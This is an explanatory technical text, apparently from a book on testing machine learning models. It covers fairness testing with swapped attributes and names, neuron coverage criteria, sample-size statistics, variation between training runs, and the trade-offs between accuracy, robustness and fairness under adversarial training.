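In text, testers can replace words that refer to a group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this to test networks that label online comments as toxic or not. They compiled lists of terms for countries, ethnic groups, races and religions, then swapped one term for another. The swap alone changed the label of 2% to 12% of the comments that contained such a term, depending on the network, the dataset and the attribute.

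ADF found more cases by also replacing ordinary words with supposed synonyms. It chooses these by looking for words that appear in similar contexts, which is a poor guide to meaning. In the study's example, it replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies". The search changed only about three words per text on average, but even so few changes can alter the meaning.

A name is often the only clue to a person's group. Economists used names to test employers long before anyone tested language models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among White Americans got about 50% more replies than those with names common among Black Americans.

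In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They gave each model matching résumés with different cues to the candidate's race and sex, and compared how often it recommended an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. This stopped working when the prompt contained realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and any difference favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models also reacted to subtler cues such as the candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal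 the bias.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so its numbers may be out of date. The study's more lasting result is that a model can pass a paired test with a bare prompt but fail the same test in a realistic setting.

The pairs also make the gap easier to interpret. If interview rates differ by 12 percentage points between two versions of the same résumés, at least 12% of the résumés received different answers in the two versions. The true share may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the rates. The group score can't exceed the causal score over a full input domain for the same reason that the gap can't exceed the share of changed answers.

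A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so testers who use paired prompts should also measure how often its answer changes when the name does not. If the answers differ for 5% of identical pairs and 6% of pairs with different names, the name accounts for very little of the variation. Names can suggest social class or age as well as race, so a test should use many names for each group.

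### Do the altered people exist?

A changed record may describe someone who is unlikely to exist. US census data from the 1990s include each person's family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband, and the data contain almost nobody like that. Search tools can produce stranger records, such as the loan to a 10-year-old that Xiao and colleagues mention. A model's answer for such a person may be arbitrary, and it would affect few if any real applicants.

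LIMI addresses this by searching only among plausible records, which it produces with a generative model that has learned from the real data how attributes occur together. It moves each candidate to the estimated boundary between the two decisions, then checks that point and one on each side.

The researchers measured how closely each tool's records resembled the real data, in single attributes and in pairs, with 100% meaning a perfect match. LIMI scored between 80% and 83%. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair averaged about 69%, Aequitas 58% and the symbolic method 49%. Realism also made the records more useful. Retraining networks on LIMI's records reduced individual discrimination, measured on random records, about three times as much as retraining on NeuronFair's.

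However, the score describes a whole set of records, so a set with a high score can still contain some impossible people. It also leaves out the twins that LIMI creates by changing only the sensitive attribute of each generated record, so a plausible record of a husband can still have an implausible twin.

A simpler remedy is to start from real people's records and change only the sensitive attribute. Xiao and colleagues also did this and compared the results with those for random records. The table shows how often changing the attribute changed the network's decision.

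| Dataset | Attribute | Random records | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| US census | Age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| German credit | Sex | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German credit | Age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical spending | Sex | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The rate was higher for real records in all six cases, and more than twice as high in two. The unrealistic records therefore understated discrimination, rather than exaggerating it as their critics might expect. One possible reason is that a trained network's decision boundary tends to run close to the real data, while many random records lie far from the boundary, where changing one attribute doesn't change the decision.

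### Proxies

A model that never receives the sensitive attribute passes every causal test on that attribute, because its input contains no such attribute to change. It may still discriminate through a proxy, which is a correlated feature such as a postcode.

Counterfactual fairness covers such cases in principle, since the tester changes the proxy along with the attribute, but it is hard to know which features to change and by how much. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) partly addresses this problem with CausalFT, an add-on for existing search tools. CausalFT estimates from the training data which features the sensitive attribute influences and selects the one with the largest effect. In the census data, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. CausalFT then lets the two records in a pair differ in both the sensitive attribute and the selected feature.

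Du and Chen paired CausalFT with six search tools and tested it on eight datasets. Adding CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) and found up to 420 more cases. Some of this gain may come from CausalFT's definition of a case, which includes pairs that differ in marital status as well as age. Other tools would not count these pairs. Whether such a pair shows age discrimination depends on whether marital status is a legitimate reason for the decision.

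CausalFT is also not a full counterfactual test. It allows only one related feature to differ and doesn't work out which value that feature would have had if the person's age had been different. It also assumes linear relationships when estimating which features influence others. Testers therefore still need to compare groups on real data, which can reveal the effect of a proxy that nobody thought of but doesn't show which feature is responsible.

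### What the number of cases means

Studies of search tools often report the number of discriminatory records found. That number depends on the tool and the experiment, as the next table shows, so it does not by itself measure how unfair the model is. All the figures are for networks that predict income from the US census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

| Tool | Study that introduced ADF | Study that introduced NeuronFair | Study that introduced LIMI (one-hour limit) |
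|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 2,930 | 1,995 | 3,484 |
| ADF | 47,644 | 33,365 | 11,540 |
| EIDIG | – | 57,386 | 12,503 |
| NeuronFair | – | 122,370 | 12,791 |
| LIMI | – | – | 86,065 |

NeuronFair found 3.7 times as many cases as ADF in its own study, but only 1.1 times as many in another study that gave each tool an hour. The studies used separately trained networks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the time limit probably explains much of the difference. In each study, the newest tool found the most cases.

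Many of the cases are near-copies. Zheng and colleagues ran NeuronFair from 1,000 starting records and allowed up to 1,000 changes around each case it found, so one discriminatory pair could produce hundreds more that differ by an hour of work or a year of age. The extra cases are useful for retraining, and comparing two tools by their counts is fair if they run on the same network with the same time limit. But a lender can't use the count to work out how many applicants the model would treat differently.

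The share of randomly drawn records whose prediction changes, as measured in Themis, comes closer to answering that question, and the same share among real applicants' records comes closer still. NeuronFair found 122,370 cases in one network, but that network changed its prediction for only 2.88% of randomly sampled records when the sex changed.

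## How much testing is enough?

Testers need a rule for when to stop, because a search tool keeps finding new failures and a team can always label more images. They can use structural coverage and stop once the tests have exercised enough of the network's internal parts, or take a statistical approach and stop once they have enough randomly drawn cases to estimate the error rate as precisely as they need.

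### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is little use for a neural network because almost any input runs nearly all the code. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead:

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons)

T is the set of test inputs, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The 10,000 standard test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three handwritten-digit classifiers.

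The toy network from the certification example illustrates the measure. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its inputs, x₁ and x₂, range here from 0 to 1.

| Test input | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0, input A alone gives 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, A covers only h₁, so the tester also needs C to cover h₂. Input B adds no coverage at either threshold, although it is the only input that switches h₂ off and so changes how the network calculates its output.

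Coverage in real networks depends just as heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that the coverage of ordinary test images in eight networks averaged 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. Full coverage can also be very easy to reach at a threshold of 0. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reached it with two inputs on a small digit classifier, and further testing found many more failures.

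### Finer criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced criteria that are harder to satisfy. Most require the tester to first run the training data through the network and record the range of each neuron's output. Suppose h₁ ranged from 0 to 2 and h₂ from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | What the tester counts | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, with k = 4 | Quarters of each neuron's training range that some output falls in | 4 of 8 |
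| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below each training range that some output reaches | 0 of 4 |
| Top-k coverage, with k = 1 | Neurons that have the highest output in their layer for some input | 1 of 2 |

No set of inputs can reach 100% on the last two criteria for this network. Neither neuron's output can fall below 0, so two of the four boundary regions are unreachable. And h₂ can't exceed h₁, because x₂ is never negative.

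Surprise adequacy compares each test input with the training data. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim (2018) argues that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". One version of the measure estimates how likely the network was to have met a similar input in training. Another uses distances between activation traces, which are lists of the neurons' outputs for an input. The tester finds the training trace that is nearest to the test input's trace and has the label the model predicted. The tester then divides the distance between those two traces by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label.

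Suppose the nearest "cat" trace is 0.15 from the test input's trace and 0.5 from the nearest "dog" trace. The input's surprise is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. A second input whose trace is 0.6 from the same "cat" trace would have a surprise of 1.2. The tester divides the range from 0 to a chosen maximum into equal intervals and measures coverage as the fraction of intervals that contain at least one input's score. With four intervals between 0 and 2, these two inputs cover half.

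### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each one three times, each time using adversarial images from a different attack, for a total of 100 networks. They ranked the networks by eight coverage criteria and by estimates of robustness, and compared the rankings using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer.

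That comparison kept the test images fixed and varied the network, so it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage is a better one. In a second comparison, which comes closer to testing this, retraining on adversarial images that raised coverage more did not produce a larger gain in robustness than retraining on those that raised it less.

Harel-Canada and colleagues instead varied the tests, by adding a term to two standard attacks that rewarded activating more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, for eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

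The design makes a poor result for coverage somewhat likely, because an attack optimized for a second goal will usually do worse at its first. The average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the largest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that coverage may still have uses and warn only against making it the goal of test generation.

Earlier studies reported that coverage-guided tests found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the studies probably found these faults because they were searching for adversarial inputs anyway, not because coverage guided the tests.

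The most direct evidence about ordinary images comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They compared seven coverage criteria with geometric diversity, which measures how different the test images are from each other. A separate, already trained network describes each image as a list of features. If V is the table of these features, with one row per image, the diversity is

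G = det(V · Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image is nearly a copy of the first, with features (0.9, 0.1), the diversity falls to 0.01.

The researchers grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, so that a test set would not score higher for hitting the same weakness repeatedly. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the errors in one cluster at a time. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of that cluster's remaining images right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

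One experiment used 60 random test sets at each of five sizes for six combinations of network and dataset, which gave 30 settings. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30. The seven coverage criteria had such a correlation in 18 of 210 cases, and the best of them in 5 of 30. If coverage were unrelated to faults, chance alone would produce about five such correlations in 210 cases.

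Diversity was still only a modest guide, with correlations of around 0.3. The comparison may also be biased towards diversity, because the same feature network supplied both the diversity score and most of the information for the clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for one such bias by clustering all the test images, whether the model had classified them correctly or not. Test sets that covered more of those clusters did not contain more faults, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

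### A redesigned criterion

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept much of this criticism and blame the way the older criteria treat neurons. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron below the threshold still passes a value on and can affect the answer. Neurons in a layer also work together. Their replacement, neural coverage (NLC), therefore measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together:

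NLC = Σ (1/m²) · Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The inner sum covers every pair of neurons in a layer of m neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, and the outer sum covers the layers. The covariance, cov, is large when two neurons' outputs both vary widely and rise and fall together.

To test the NLC criterion, Yuan and colleagues compared real film reviews with sets made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. The real reviews scored 1,280 on NLC, a shuffled set of the same size scored 11, and a shuffled set ten times that size scored 133. Most of the older criteria gave the largest shuffled set the highest score.

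Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. (Kim also invented surprise adequacy, a rival criterion.) For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the original two tests.

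Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if they come last, it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer alone also supplied more than 89% of the total score.

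In an image classifier, noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images produced almost the same spread of neuron activity as the full test set, which challenges the assumption that altered copies of so few inputs make a poor test set. For a tester deciding when to stop, the main problem with NLC is that it has no maximum, so a score of 1,280 can't be converted into a share of the work done.

The older criteria give a coverage percentage, but none of these studies found a percentage above which a network is reliable, and coverage doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong. Testers can still use it to decide where to look next, because a group of neurons that no test has activated may be worth investigating.

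### Choosing which inputs to label

When labels are expensive, testers may want to label the inputs the model is most likely to get wrong. A simple method is to sort inputs by the probability the model assigns to its own answer and label those with the lowest probability first. This method misses mistakes the model makes confidently.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs. An input is ambiguous if the most similar training examples support another label almost as strongly as the predicted one, as with a blurred digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. It is atypical if it lies far from the training examples with the predicted label, as with a letter that the model confidently classifies as a 4.

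The researchers compared their method, DuFP, with 23 others on six image and text tasks, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. They scored each method by how early its ordering placed the wrong predictions. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four.

Labelling only the most suspicious inputs finds errors with less labelling but overstates the model's error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 unlabelled images, and the tester labels the 500 most suspicious ones and finds 200 errors. The error rate among the labelled images is 40%, although the true rate is 5%.

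A tester can get both benefits by sampling at random within groups. If the method flags 1,000 of the 10,000 images as suspicious, the tester can label a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the rest. If the model gets 60 of the first 200 wrong (30%) and 4 of the second 200 (2%), the estimated error rate for all the images is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%.

### How many cases to label

For a random sample, the number of cases follows from the precision that the tester wants. The margin of error that Themis calculates, 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) at 95% confidence, also applies to an error rate p measured on n independent cases. Setting it equal to the desired margin e and solving for n gives

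n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a tester needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The tester has to guess this rate in advance, and if the true rate turns out to be 10%, the margin for 1,825 cases grows to about 1.4 points.

Estimating a subgroup's error rate with the same precision takes about 1,825 cases from that subgroup. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would need about 91,000 people to include that many of its members. It is far cheaper to recruit from the group separately, then weight each group by its share of users when calculating the overall rate. Comparing two groups takes more cases. If each group's error rate has a margin of one percentage point, the difference between them has a margin of about 1.4 points, and reducing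 that to one point takes about 3,650 cases per group.

The formula breaks down if the model makes no mistakes, as in Themis's stopping rule. The tester can instead ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean result surprising. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the same 3/n rule as for random changes to an image:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

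With no failures in 3,000 test cases, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 0.1%. A hospital that runs the model on a million scans a year could still see up to about 1,000 mistakes. If one of the 3,000 cases fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,750 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

Testers should choose the number of test cases before they start. Someone who checks the results after every batch and stops at the first good result has more chances to pass a bad model, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

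### When 3,000 cases are not 3,000 cases

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 30 video clips of 100 frames each. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of cases per clip and ρ is the correlation between results from the same clip. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 3,000 frames are worth about 59 independent cases. No failures would then show only that the error rate is probably below about 5%. The same problem arises when many searches use photographs of the same few hundred people, as in the police face-matching test.

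The cases must also come from the conditions of use, so results on adversarial cases cannot be read in this way. If an attack tries 3,000 altered versions of a stop sign and none fools the model, it does not follow that the failure rate under attack is probably below 0.1%, because those versions came from one attack method and a different attack may succeed at the first attempt. Similarly, 2,000 successes in 3,000 tries would not mean that the model will misread two-thirds of the signs on the road.

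Part of an adversarial test can still be statistical. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 images at random, attacks each one, and finds that the model still labels 700 correctly. The tester can be 95% confident that the model would withstand the same attack on 67% to 73% of future images of that kind. This margin accounts only for the random choice of images, so a different attack could give a result outside it.

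### Many subgroups, many false alarms

A test at the usual 5% significance level reports a difference in about one of every 20 comparisons where none exists. That is tolerable for a single comparison. But a tester who divides people by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands has 40 intersectional groups. If the model treats them all alike and the tester compares each with a fixed standard, about two will seem to differ from it by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is

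1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Comparing every group with every other is worse, because 40 groups make 780 pairs, of which about 39 would raise false alarms.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 groups, each comparison is tested at the 0.125% level instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. To keep the same margin of error, the tester needs about 2.7 times as many people in each group. Without them, the correction makes real differences easier to miss, especially in the smallest groups.

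A less strict method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. It suits a first look at many groups, after which the tester can collect new data on the few that stand out. If a group's error rate was high only by chance, it will probably be lower in the new data. Testers should also report how many groups they compared, since one significant difference is much weaker evidence after 40 comparisons than after one.

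### The same recipe can produce different models

All these margins describe one trained model, and a team that repeats the training will get a different one. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates these random choices, doesn't always make the results identical. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over millions of steps.

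Models trained on the same data may score the same on an ordinary test and still have learned different things. For example, one cancer model may rely on tissue and another partly on the scanner's identity number. Both can do equally well at the hospital that supplied the data, but the second will do worse at a hospital with different scanners. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call this underspecification, because the training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of these models the team gets.

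*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. With 50,000 test images, sampling error could account for only about 0.2 of the 2.4 points.

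They found the same pattern when they tested by group. Skin-condition classifiers with almost equal overall accuracy differed more on some skin types. Some of this variation is expected, because smaller groups give noisier results. But a team that looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer one classifier to another, even if one was less accurate for patients with some skin types.

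In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Shangshu Qian, Hung Viet Pham and colleagues measured how much fairness scores vary between identical training runs. They repeatedly trained models using 22 methods for reducing bias and five ordinary baselines, with the same data, settings, software, hardware and random seed each time. The scores still varied by up to 12.6%. Only 34.4% of the fairness papers they surveyed had used more than one identical run, so some reported improvements in fairness may have been due to chance.

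More test cases don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose a training recipe produces models whose gap in error rates between two groups averages 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the limit is 5 points, about a quarter of the models will exceed it, however precisely the team measures each one. To estimate that share, the team has to train several models and test them all.

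A team that has measured the gap in ten models can reasonably release the one with the smallest gap if it tests that model again on new data. The first measurement is probably smaller than the model's true gap, because the model with the best of ten results is likely to have benefited from chance.

### What to retest after an update

Passing a test applies only to the trained version of a model that was tested, not to other versions with the same training recipe or product name. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix one function and leave the rest unchanged, but retraining a model can change every weight. Dong and colleagues remark that the retrained model may be "like a new model".

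| What changed | What the team should retest |
|---|---|
| The weights, through retraining, further training or compression | Everything. Attacks must search again, because images that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. |
| A supplier's model, which the team can't inspect | Everything, as for new weights |
| The decision threshold only | All error rates, overall and by group. Stored scores are enough for fixed test inputs, but attacks must run again. |
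| The camera, image processing or prompt template | Accuracy, natural perturbations, attacks and group differences, all with the new inputs |
| The users or the conditions of use | Accuracy and group differences on a new random sample, and any natural perturbations that have become more common |

Much of this testing takes less work the second time, because the team can reuse its labelled images, its metamorphic relations and the altered inputs that people have already checked.

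A test of a new version should compare it with the old one case by case as well as by total errors. Suppose the old version of a speech recognizer got 500 of 10,000 recordings wrong and the new one gets 480 wrong, so the overall error rate falls from 5% to 4.8%. The new version may have corrected 170 of the old mistakes and made 150 new ones. Suppose also that 1,000 of the recordings are of people who speak one dialect, and that the old version's error rate was 5% for every group. If 60 of the new mistakes and only 20 of the corrections are in those 1,000 recordings, the error rate for that dialect rises to 9%, while the rate for everyone else falls to 4.3%.

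If a team tests many updates on the same 10,000 recordings, the score can overstate how well the model will do on new ones. Each time the team keeps the version that scores best, it selects partly for luck on those recordings. A team that updates often needs a supply of newly labelled random cases, and should leave some of them unused until it has chosen the version to release.

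## Do accuracy, robustness and fairness conflict?

Improving a model on one test often makes it worse on another. Sometimes this is provably unavoidable, because no model could do well on both tests with the data in question. In other cases the loss comes from a particular training method or a shortage of data, and may be avoidable.

### A task with a proved conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed that this loss can be unavoidable. They constructed a simple task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust.

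Each input has a label, +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label in 95% of cases and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if it is −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time because the random parts mostly cancel out. A model that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

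Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature moves its centre from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, barely changes. A model that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a cleverer combination of features cannot get around this. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and a model is wrong on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

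robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a model with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The trade-off arises, for example, on inputs whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features lean positive. Without an attack, these inputs have the label +1 and a misleading strong feature, as 5% of +1 cases do. Under attack, they have the label −1, a correct strong feature and weak features that the attacker has reversed, as 95% of −1 cases do. The model can't tell the two cases apart, and more training data would not help it do so. For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it gives up on these inputs, it can gain at most 95/5, or 19, points of robust accuracy.

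### Do real images resemble this task?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images with different labels are much better separated. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by 0.031 (8/255). In the three other datasets, the smallest distance was also at least three times the attack limit, after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images.

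With this much separation, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. If an attacker changes an image by 0.031, it is still at least 0.181 from every image in another class, so a classifier that assigns the class of the nearest image will give the right label after any allowed change. But this classifier needs a copy of every image that could occur in each class. If it has only the training images, a new photograph of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train a good classifier.

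Both proofs are right, but they concern different data. In the task with weak features, the same input can occur with either label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in that task does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection is reasonable because, after the attack, nearly all the evidence in the input favours the other label, so a model that predicts that label is arguably not making a mistake.

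Yang and colleagues also found evidence that the loss of accuracy in practice comes from poor generalization. After adversarial training, one network correctly labelled 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images, and 93.5% when they were attacked. On new images, it correctly labelled 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% with one.

Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training to improve generalization. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A network trained in the ordinary way with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

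### More data and larger models

Robust models lose less accuracy than they did then. Bunzel compares the average clean accuracy of the robust models published each year with the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model available. Between 2020 and 2024, the gap narrowed from 14.9 to 8.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0 to 13.7 on ImageNet. The best ordinary models hardly improved in those years, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because robust models became more accurate.

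These gaps overstate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models from all years were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the average difference was 17.5 points, or 14.0 points when only models of the same design were compared.

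In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. They trained their best model on 500 million examples, about seven in eight of which came from an image generator. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.68%, and its robust accuracy was 73.71%, a record at the time. Both figures are far above those of the 2020 networks, so accuracy and robustness can rise together when training improves.

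Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked images, will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. To find out what limits it, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their model. They got about 64% right, about 25 percentage points lower than on the original versions. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, human robust accuracy would also be about 90%.

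The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. More than a quarter of this model's apparent errors were therefore not clear errors. Changes of 8/255 usually don't change what a picture shows, but an attack on a very robust model has to alter the features that people also use. The estimate comes from only three raters, all from the research team, but it agrees with the one from the training experiments.

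According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger image models are generally more robust, but larger language models are not consistently so.

### Adversarial training and unequal classes

A model's average robustness can improve while some classes gain much less than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class.

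| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Error under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the cat class by 23.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 17.3 points. For the car class, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points and accuracy under attack rose by 65.7. Whether the clean results became less equal depends on the measure. The gap in clean accuracy between the two classes tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but the ratio of their clean error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7.

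The larger differences might simply reflect the fall in average accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue for a further cause, using a task with an easy class whose examples lie close together and a hard class whose examples are more spread out. In one dimension, the easy class might be centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors overall is then at −0.34, where it misclassifies 4.9% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

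If an attacker can move every example by 1, the centres of the two classes are in effect closer together, at −1 and 1. The best boundary under attack is at 0.24, nearer the centre of the hard class. On unaltered examples, this boundary misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard class. The average error rises by only 1.6 points, so the loss of average accuracy explains little of the wider gap between the classes.

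This proves that robust training can favour an easy class, at least in such a task. It doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, where the easy classes also lost clean accuracy.

### Object classes and demographic groups

Unequal performance across object classes, such as cats and cars, is not a form of discrimination. A classifier chooses between these classes, so moving a boundary to recognise more dogs may directly cause it to misclassify more cats. Demographic groups usually lie within a class. For example, a pedestrian detector should label both children and adults "pedestrian", so finding more children need not mean missing more adults. Xu and colleagues warn that robust face recognition might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but their experiments cover only objects and digits.

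In *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), Vedant Nanda, Samuel Dooley and colleagues estimated how far inputs from different groups lie from a network's decision boundary. Their data included two face datasets, and in almost all cases some groups were easier to attack than others. The study shows that robustness can differ between demographic groups, but not that adversarial training generally makes the difference worse.

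Robust training can also make a model fairer. A study by Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues, described in the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022), found that text classifiers trained to withstand word substitutions came closer to equalized odds. This is plausible because replacing a word that refers to one group with a word that refers to another is itself a word substitution.

### Attempts to protect the weakest class

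Xu and colleagues designed a training method called Fair Robust Learning to narrow the gaps between classes. It repeatedly measures each class's errors on images held back from training. If a class's error rate exceeds the average by more than a set margin, the method gives that class's errors more weight or uses stronger attacks on its training images. Extra weight alone was not enough, because when they increased the weight on the deer class's errors near the decision boundary, those errors fell but errors on unaltered deer images rose.

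The table shows the results of combining both adjustments, with a margin of five points.

| | Average clean error | Average error under attack | Worst class's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Fair Robust Learning | 17.0% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 9.4% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| House numbers, Fair Robust Learning | 7.7% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

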